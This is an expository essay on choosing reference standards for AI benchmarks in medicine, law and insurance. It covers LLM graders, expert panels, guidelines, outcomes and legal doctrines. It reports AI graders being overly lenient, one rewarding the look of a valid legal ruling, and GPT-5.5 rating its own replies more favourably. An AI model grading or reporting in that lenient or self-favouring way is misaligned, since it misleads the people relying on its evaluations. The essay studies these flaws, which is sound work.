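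A grader that applies a rubric faithfully also reproduces its weaknesses. Given at most the first 50 tokens of a published hospital case, or about 40 words, GPT-5 included the right diagnosis in a list of ten for 42% of cases, but put it first in only 12%. A rubric that gives full credit for a correct diagnosis anywhere in the list therefore rewards good guessing. Given equally short openings from the four Landmark test cases, GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the points on each. One patient had pernicious anaemia, but GPT-5's three diagnoses were an underactive thyroid, iron deficiency and depression. The Landmark rubric rewards orderly reasoning, so a physician might have given the same marks, and replacing the grader would not fix the problem.

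### When graders agree with each other

Some benchmarks use several graders and treat their agreement as a sign of quality. Agreement measures reliability, which is whether different graders give an answer the same score. Validity is a separate property, which is whether the scores track what they are supposed to measure, here the experts' judgement.

Suppose handlers would approve 50 of 100 letters, and three graders all approve the same 80 letters, including those 50. The graders always agree with each other, so their kappa is 1. But they agree with the handlers on only 70 letters, for a kappa of 0.40. Adding a fourth grader that approved the same 80 letters would not change either kappa. Li and colleagues describe the related danger that a grader that shares training data with the model it is grading may also have the same gaps in knowledge. Agreement between the two could then result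 from either accurate grading or shared ignorance.

Bedi and colleagues used a jury of three language models to score free-text answers for accuracy, completeness and clarity. The jury was reliable. The team tried seven combinations of three models, and on 12 of 13 benchmarks every combination picked the same best and worst performers.

To check the jury's validity, 20 clinicians rated 56 answers on the same criteria. This gave the intraclass correlations mentioned earlier, 0.47 between the jury and the clinicians and 0.43 between clinicians. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the jury agreed with clinicians more than clinicians agreed with each other, but this need not mean that it judged better. BERTScore, which only measures how closely a text resembles a reference answer, also exceeded the clinicians' figure, at 0.44, though it does not assess whether advice is safe.

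The jury also benefited from averaging three scores. With only 56 answers, the 95% interval around an ordinary correlation of 0.47 would run from about 0.24 to 0.65, so a lead of 0.04 could easily be chance. The jury still has plenty of room to improve. If both 0.47 and 0.43 refer to single clinicians, a jury that fully captured the clinicians' shared view would correlate with each of them at about √0.43, or 0.66.

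### Permissive grading when facts are missing

Afrasyab, whose clinicians' kappas appeared earlier, was mainly studying how AI systems respond when they lack information. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and had four models reply. An appropriate reply would point out the gap, express uncertainty or ask a question, not give confident advice. Four graders from different companies judged all 200 replies, and two independent clinicians judged 50 of them. On those 50, the shares they considered appropriate were:

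| Grader or clinician | Replies judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% |
| More lenient clinician | 70% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| Stricter clinician | 52% |

The graders agreed with each other fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.65 across all the replies. Their individual kappas with the stricter clinician ranged from 0.26 to 0.55. All four graders approved 31 of the 50 replies in the sample, but the stricter clinician approved only 74% of those 31 and the more lenient one 84%.

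All four graders were clearly more permissive than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more permissive than the other clinician. The clinicians agreed only moderately with each other, so part of the graders' apparent weakness comes from having no single standard to match. Afrasyab suggests that the clinicians may have followed different but defensible policies. One may want a chatbot to ask questions before advising, while the other may accept cautious advice that states its assumptions.

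Adding graders did not reliably help. Kappa with the stricter clinician was 0.30 when a reply needed at least two of the four votes to pass, and 0.56, about the same as for Grok alone, when it needed all four. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the sample is too small to say which voting rule is best. Still, the results are a reason to test the rule against experts instead of assuming that a majority vote is most accurate.

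The choice of grader can also change a ranking. When GPT-5.5 graded its own replies, it marked 14% of them as overconfident, which placed it second of the four models. The other three graders marked 30% as overconfident, which placed it third. Buckley and colleagues looked for the same bias towards a model's own replies on four of their tasks and found no consistent sign of it, so a benchmark maker has to check for it each time.

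The deletions were crude: most messages in the human-graded sample broke off mid-word, and 14 of the 33 distinct prompts could still be answered. But the faulty prompts do not seem to explain the graders' leniency, because the gap between graders and clinicians was wider on the replies where Afrasyab judged that important clinical information really was missing.

### Human-rights cases and a Polish exam

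The evidence from law is thinner and less encouraging. Namazov and colleagues tested three open models, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Gemma 2, as graders of passages meant to explain why the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. Two computer methods and a legal expert each selected passages from the same ten cases, producing 30 documents. A second expert and the three models then judged whether the passages supported the finding and whether they were sufficient to reach it.

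Kappa between the models and the expert ranged from −0.23 to 0.40, depending on the model, the question and the prompt. Even the best result had a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.71. The sample is small, and the expert rejected most of the computer-selected passages on both questions, so kappa depends heavily on a few documents. The study can't show how often a second lawyer would have agreed with the expert.

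In one experiment, automated graders became more reliable without becoming more valid. Some prompts included the expert's comments on other cases as examples. When the researchers polished the wording of those comments, Mixtral and Gemma's kappa with each other on the sufficiency question rose from 0.52 to 0.87, but their kappas with the expert stayed at about 0.2. A researcher who checked only whether the two models agreed would have thought the new prompt was much better.

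*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o as a grader with an official examining committee. Three models took the exam for membership of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The written part required them to draft a judgment and score at least 50 out of 100 to pass. The committee marked the drafts, and GPT-4o graded them separately using the official criteria and a correct legal analysis.

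| Model that wrote the draft | Committee's total | GPT-4o's total | Committee, use of law (out of 30) | GPT-4o, use of law (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee failed all three drafts, and GPT-4o passed them comfortably. Subtracting a fixed number of points from GPT-4o's scores would not correct them, because it also missed most of the difference in quality between the drafts. The committee's scores for the best and worst drafts differed by 29 points, and GPT-4o's by only five. The two were much closer on language and style, worth ten points, where GPT-4o gave every draft 8 and the committee gave 7, 7 and 3. The committee observed that GPT-4.1's draft looked like a genuine ruling until read carefully, and GPT-4o seems to have rewarded that appearance.

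Three drafts are too few to estimate how often graders fail in this way, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The committee may also have known that it was marking AI work, since the models took the exam separately, after the human candidates. But strictness towards AI is unlikely to explain the marks for use of law. The committee found that the drafts cited irrelevant provisions, and in Claude's case some that do not exist. A grader given the correct analysis should have detected these faults.

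### Testing a grader before relying on it

A test set should include bad letters like Bielik's draft. An insurer that checks its grader only on competent letters will never find out that the grader also gives 85 out of 100 to a hopeless one. Buckley and colleagues recommend starting with 50 to 100 answers that range from poor to excellent, with at least two physicians scoring each. The test cases should not also be used for training, and a grader that succeeded on someone else's task still needs to be tested on one's own.

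They also advise looking at which scores the grader confuses, as well as the overall agreement rate. The insurer could count the letters that the handlers rejected but the grader would have approved.

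## Which experts should set the standard

An automated grader trained on one panel's scores reproduces that panel's preferences, so someone has to decide whose preferences to use. The right choice depends on what the score is for. Buckley and colleagues ask whether a medical benchmark should compare models with average or expert physicians, and with generalists or subspecialists. In insurance and law, the standard could also be a written rule, a later outcome, a court's ruling or the view of the people affected.

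### Typical practitioners and specialists

The best reason to use typical practitioners is that a model would assist or replace them. Someone who doesn't ask a chatbot about a rash will usually see an ordinary doctor, not a professor of dermatology. The main objection is that typical practitioners make common mistakes, and a model that repeats them would score well.

Practitioners may also describe care differently in a benchmark than they deliver it at work. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, examined the 1,135 criteria that clinicians had set for HealthBench Professional. About 86% of the criteria on clinical facts or decisions matched a passage in a guideline or similar document. In large studies of real care, doctors followed guidelines only an estimated 55% to 60% of the time. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that doctors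 who write criteria tend to describe textbook care. A benchmark maker who wants the standard to reflect typical practice should collect doctors' decisions on cases instead of asking them for rules.

An older study, *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), shows that a specialist working alone may not do much better than a colleague with broader training, even though specialists should know more, particularly about rare problems. The study covered diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes. Three retina specialists and three other ophthalmologists separately graded 1,813 photographs on a five-point scale. The specialists then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus, which became the answer key.

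| Graders | Share of moderate or worse disease detected |
|---|---|
| Each ophthalmologist alone | 75–76% |
| Each retina specialist alone | 74–82% |
| Majority of the three ophthalmologists | 84% |
| Majority of the three retina specialists | 88% |

Two of the three specialists detected slightly less disease than any of the ophthalmologists, even though the answer key came from the specialists' own discussions. But they raised fewer false alarms.

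Experts' specialty matters more in some tasks than in others. It made no reliable difference to how HealthBench's physicians graded, but anaesthesiologists scored poorly on the pain-relief test when geriatricians formed the panel. Specialists can also have priorities that other competent professionals don't share.

### Who sits on the panel

An "expert panel" can include people with very different levels of training. In *AI-assisted assessment of bowel preparation from patient-generated images for pre-procedure triage*, a colorectal surgeon, a trainee surgeon and a medical graduate student judged whether patients were ready for a bowel examination. When they disagreed, a two-to-one vote normally settled the label, so the trainee and the student could outvote the surgeon. Such votes settled the labels for 536 of the 1,018 images. If each of the three was the odd one out equally often, the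 surgeon was outvoted on about 179 of them.

Some reference standards involve no one from the relevant specialty. For *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, a medical student and a first-year radiology trainee identified patients' conditions from written notes, and a senior radiologist checked some of their work. The paper acknowledges that some conditions may have needed an internal medicine physician or a professional medical coder. The two annotators never labelled the same notes, so their rate of agreement is unknown.

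A broad panel brings in more kinds of experience, but only a few of its members answer each question. *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, drew on gynaecologists, cancer specialists, orthopaedic surgeons and fertility nurses, and four to six of them answered each question. An orthopaedic surgeon may be the best judge of a question about bone loss and a poor judge of one about fertility treatment. Benchmark makers should therefore publish who answered each question, as well as the whole panel's qualifications.

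### Votes and discussions

A majority vote reduces the influence of any one person. If the three retina specialists had missed disease independently, a majority of them would have detected about 87% of it, close to the 88% their vote actually detected. But voting can't recover what most of the panel overlooked. The specialists' vote missed 25 of the 210 photographs that showed moderate or worse disease according to the final key.

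Discussion helps when one expert has noticed something that the others can recognise once they look again. Discussion raised the severity grade of 97 photographs above the specialists' majority vote and lowered it for 16. Krause and colleagues compared the final key with the ophthalmologists' vote and found that the most common cause of disagreement was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Dust specks and other image faults also misled graders.

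The choice between a vote and a discussion affected how much an AI system seemed to have improved. The team measured three versions of its system by AUC, the probability that the system ranks a randomly chosen diseased image above a healthy one:

| Version of the system | Key from specialists' vote | Key from specialists' discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| With sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
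| Final | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The versions rank in the same order under both keys. But the last round of changes raised the score by 0.026 against the discussion and by only 0.008 against the vote, so a developer using the vote might have thought those changes were hardly worth making.

Adjudication has its own weakness, because the experts may change the standard while they discuss it. The retina specialists found grey areas in the official grading scale and agreed on sharper definitions. They said afterwards that they had been more precise than doctors usually are in practice. Ophthalmologists who disagreed with the adjudicated answer had therefore sometimes missed a lesion, but sometimes they just did not know about the new definition.

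Adjudicated keys can also contain plain errors. *Evaluating Encoder and Decoder Models for Extended Clinical Concept Recognition* rechecked 200 cases from its adjudicated key and found that eight needed correction. The study had not kept the annotators' original answers, so it couldn't measure how much the annotators had disagreed. It advises readers to treat a model's score as agreement with the consensus.

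Chen, Mermel and Liu (2021), in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, propose a general rule that researchers without a reference standard should report "agreement" and drop words such as "accuracy". They define a reference standard as either a widely accepted test or a substitute that closely tracks what happens to patients.

Scoring models against an imperfect answer key can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose a panel gives the right answer to 90% of yes-or-no questions. A perfect model agrees with the panel 90% of the time, while a model that makes exactly the same mistakes as the panel agrees 100% of the time. A model that is also right 90% of the time, but makes unrelated mistakes, agrees only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

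These errors may also affect particular groups of patients. *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating medical AI, gives the example of a disease that doctors have underdiagnosed in one group. A model that detects the missed cases looks less accurate for that group than one that repeats the doctors' bias.

### Written guidelines

In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) criticise HealthBench for relying on physicians' opinions rather than clinical guidelines. They argue that this could turn regional habits and personal quirks into a global standard. They want to link each scoring criterion to a dated guideline, give stronger evidence more weight, and let local circumstances override the general rule. A guideline can rest on trials with thousands of patients, and anyone can look up what it recommends.

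The Kenyan team is partly concerned with which diseases and health systems a benchmark covers. HealthBench has little on neglected tropical diseases, and its advice may not match the guidelines that doctors in poorer countries use. The argument is plausible, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that the team ran no evaluation, so the effect on models' scores is unknown. If most criteria already come from guidelines, as in HealthBench Professional, replacing opinion with guidelines may change less than replacing one country's guidelines with another's.

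Other researchers have started to build benchmarks of this kind. *GAPS* (2025) generates its rubrics automatically from guidelines. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) draws on about 40,000 documents and links each medical criterion to a passage in a specific version of a document, which should make it easier to find the criteria that need revision when a guideline changes. It also sorts the documents into three tiers, with current evidence-based guidelines at the top and textbooks at the bottom, but nobody has validated these tiers as a measure of quality.

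Kaul and Khurshid object that guidelines go out of date and can't cover every patient. One of their examples is an 87-year-old woman with heart disease and swollen feet. Her physician realised that diltiazem was causing the swelling and that a second drug, given to treat the swelling, was lowering her potassium. The physician stopped the diltiazem and reduced the second drug, and she improved. OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for clinicians, recommended more of the second drug in an answer it described as guideline-directed.

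This case shows how a grader using a rubric drawn only from guidelines could mark the better plan wrong. It is one published success, chosen to make a point, so we can't infer from it how often guidelines lead to bad advice.

### Later outcomes

Outcomes can show that a whole panel was wrong, which no count of opinions can do. Kaul and Khurshid illustrate the problem with 5,105 HealthBench cases in which two clinicians and GPT-4.1 each judged whether a response was factually correct:

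| Verdicts | Cases |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and both clinicians agree | 3,380 |
| The two clinicians disagree | 1,258 |
| GPT-4.1 disagrees with both clinicians | 467 |

If GPT-4.1 was right every time, the clinicians were right 78.5% of the time on average. If it was right only when all three agreed, its accuracy was 66.2% and theirs was about 88%. Both extremes are unlikely, but the verdicts alone are not enough to determine the true accuracies.

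Kaul and Khurshid want benchmarks to use the results of real treatments, especially from randomised trials. A doctor sees what happened after the chosen treatment but never what would have happened after another. A trial estimates the difference by giving comparable groups of patients different treatments. The main drawback is that a trial usually reports an average effect, and a treatment that helps most people may still be wrong for a particular patient. Of 4,609 published evaluations of language models in medicine, Kaul and Khurshid also found only 16 reusable tests of treatment based on real outcomes.

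In insurance, a ready source of outcomes is the record of past disputes. Manathunga and Doan (2026), in *Predicting Workers’ Compensation Dispute Outcomes with Large Language Models*, collected 15,406 decisions by the North Carolina Industrial Commission, which settles disputes over benefits for people injured at work. They asked eight models, from GPT-3.5 to o4-mini, whether the worker had won. The models saw either the list of issues in dispute or the commission's findings of fact. The figures below are percentages of correct predictions:

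| Material | Always predicting a win | Older text-analysis methods, average | Eight language models, average | Eight language models, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues only | 63.2 | 65.8 | 51.0 | 38–56 |
| Findings of fact | 64.5 | 70.3 | 83.7 | 76–87 |

Given only the issues, all eight models did worse than someone who always predicted a win for the worker. Gemini 2.0 Flash came last because it predicted a loss nearly every time.

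The 83.7% is less useful as a forecast than it looks. The findings of fact appear in the same document as the award, so the commission wrote them when it decided the case. One finding reports a doctor's opinion that the growths on a worker's hands had nothing to do with the accident, and its inclusion strongly suggests that the worker lost. Manathunga and Doan assume that both sides could have known the facts in advance, but the sides often dispute them before a hearing. A fairer test would use only documents written before the hearing.

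The outcomes also required judgement. A worker may win medical costs and lose a claim for wages, so a person read each award and recorded a win if the commission had granted most of the worker's requests. In 14% of cases, most of the models disagreed with that label. Manathunga and Doan checked a few of these and thought the human label was right. The data also leave out workers who accepted the insurer's first decision, so an insurer can't assume that the same share of all its injured workers would win.

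Even a perfect forecast of who wins a case would not measure the quality of the legal work. Yang and colleagues, who point out that a strong brief can lose, consider a test in which lawyers read two briefs and guess which side won. They explain that the lawyers could guess correctly by noticing which side had the better facts, or guess wrong even if they judged the writing and argument well. A fairer comparison would give several lawyers or models the same side of the same case.

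### Negligence and the responsible minority

English law has a rule for deciding cases on which experts disagree. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a hospital gave a patient electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant, and he broke his hips during the treatment. Some doctors used relaxants routinely, while others thought them too risky. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital.

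One objection is that this lets a profession excuse its own bad habits. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, addressed it in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy had suffered brain damage after his breathing failed in hospital, and the question was whether a competent doctor would have put a tube into his airway beforehand. Five experts said yes and three said no. The court ruled that an expert opinion must withstand logical analysis, which includes weighing the risks against the benefits, but that judges would rarely have reason to reject one. It accepted the minority's opinion and ruled for the hospital.

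A benchmark scored by majority vote would have marked the winning position wrong. Under the courts' approach, the benchmark's makers would list every answer that a responsible group of experts supports and can justify, and accept any of them. The number of supporters would matter less than their reasons. In the floor claim, the answer of the handler who would refuse might be accepted if it relied on the wording of the exclusion, but not if it relied on a misreading of the date on the plumber's report.

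This test is suited to identifying unacceptable answers, as negligence law is meant to identify unacceptable conduct. It is less useful for finding the best answer, because a model can pass by always giving the least demanding advice that some experts would defend. American law is similarly one-sided in how it treats guidelines. According to Kaul and Khurshid, following a guideline may protect a physician from a malpractice claim, but departing from one is not in itself malpractice.

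### When disagreement decides the claim

Another rule in insurance law is *contra proferentem*. If a policy's wording has two reasonable meanings, a court may choose the one that favours the customer, because the insurer wrote the policy and could have made it clearer. In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 applies this rule to consumer contracts generally. Many American courts apply a similar rule to insurance policies.

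Under this rule, a split among reasonable readers can settle the claim. Suppose the ten handlers say only what the gradual-damage exclusion means, not what caused the rot. Seven think it excludes rot from any slow leak. Three think it excludes ordinary wear but not rot from a leaking pipe, which the policy otherwise covers.

| Handlers who think the exclusion applies | Handlers who think it does not | Answer key by vote | Answer key if both readings are reasonable |
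|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Excluded | (only one reading) |
| 7 | 3 | Excluded | Covered |
| 3 | 7 | Covered | Covered |

In the second row, most of the panel wrongly answers "excluded", so a model that correctly answers "covered" agrees with only three handlers. A label such as "unclear", which *LegalBench* uses, would be incomplete, because the insurer still has to decide whether to pay and there is a legal rule for resolving the doubt.

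The vote is only evidence of ambiguity, because a court decides whether a reading is reasonable. A clear sentence doesn't become ambiguous because three careless handlers misread it. English judges usually try to settle the meaning by other methods before they turn to this rule. Handlers may also be the wrong panel if the court asks how an ordinary customer would understand the words. In the lay survey described earlier, 17% of people thought the sculptor's policy covered her leaking bathtub of paint. A judge couldn't use a fixed percentage to decide whether that minority's reading was reasonable.

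The rule also applies only to disagreement about wording. If three handlers would pay in part because they think damp in the wall caused half of the rot, they disagree with their colleagues about a fact, and the homeowner doesn't automatically get the benefit of the doubt. A benchmark maker who stores only "full", "part" and "refuse" can't tell whether the handlers disagreed about the wording or the facts. The panel should say separately what the policy means and what caused the damage.

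### The people affected

Patients, claimants and clients have to live with the decision, and on some questions they know more than the experts. Guha and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for tenants facing eviction. Its answers should be correct, but also clear and suited to someone who may be about to lose their home. Tenants can judge better than lawyers whether they understood an answer.

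The law sometimes gives patients' views priority too. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a doctor had not told a pregnant woman with diabetes about a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The baby was seriously injured. The UK Supreme Court ruled that doctors must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would think it significant. A panel of doctors who would all have failed to mention the risk would therefore be the wrong standard for a model that advises patients about risks.

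The main objection is that people often can't check technical advice, and may prefer a confident mistake to a careful answer. They also have an interest in the result. Nearly every homeowner with a rotten floor wants full payment, while other customers share the cost through their premiums. One way to avoid this bias is to ask policyholders with no claim of their own what they would expect the policy to cover. That would measure expectations fairly but would not show where the water came from.

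### One answer under eight standards

A model that recommends part payment for the kitchen floor can pass or fail depending on the standard. For the table, we assume that a specialist in damp would pay in part, that the handlers agree on full payment after discussion, that builders later trace half of the rot to the wall, and that most policyholders would expect full payment.

| Standard | Pay in full | Pay in part | Refuse |
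|---|---|---|---|
| One typical handler, chosen at random | 60% chance of passing | 30% chance | 10% chance |
| Specialist in damp | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Vote of the ten handlers | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Discussion among the ten handlers | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Exclusion read literally | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| What the builders find | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Court that finds the exclusion ambiguous | Depends on the damp | Depends on the damp | Fails |
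| Most policyholders | Passes | Fails | Fails |

Under the courts' approach to negligence, all three answers could pass if the handlers gave good reasons for them. A developer who tried every standard and published the best result could therefore make almost any model look good. Benchmark makers should choose the standard before testing any models and explain why it suits the intended use.

### Which standard for which purpose

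Model makers screening for safety need to know which answers are dangerous, not which is most popular. A sensible standard is the range of answers that responsible specialists can defend, checked against outcomes where these are known. NOHARM comes close to this standard by counting an error as severe only if all three physicians independently called it severe.

Safety tests also need separate results for the patients most at risk. Guha and colleagues describe a system that detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.87 overall, but 0.77 for patients without a chest drain, whose condition was still untreated. The overall score was higher because it included many patients who already had drains and needed the system least.

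An insurer that wants to compare a model with its staff should use typical handlers who work from the same file, with the same time and tools. It can then use the leave-one-out test to check whether the model agrees with the handlers as closely as another handler would. Specialists can review the cases on which the model and the staff disagree.

A model that forecasts decisions should be measured against the real decisions of whoever will decide the case. For the floor claim, the decider might be the insurer's handlers at first and the ombudsman later. The St. Gallen vote would be a good standard for predicting what those breast cancer specialists recommend, but a weaker one for what a local hospital does.

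Advice to a client needs more than a forecast. Suppose the insurer offers the homeowner £4,000 of an £8,000 claim, and there is a 30% chance that the ombudsman would order full payment. The offer will most likely stand. But complaining to the ombudsman is free, so if the homeowner can keep the offer open, a complaint is worth £1,200 on average (0.3 × £4,000). A model that predicts "pay in part" is right about the likely decision, but it would give bad advice if it told the homeowner not to complain.

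The client's priorities also matter. Someone who can't use their kitchen may prefer £4,000 this week to a good chance of £8,000 after several months. In a benchmark for advice, lawyers should therefore check the law and the estimated chances, and clients should say whether the answer helped them choose. Each case should also state the client's circumstances so that the lawyers don't have to guess them.
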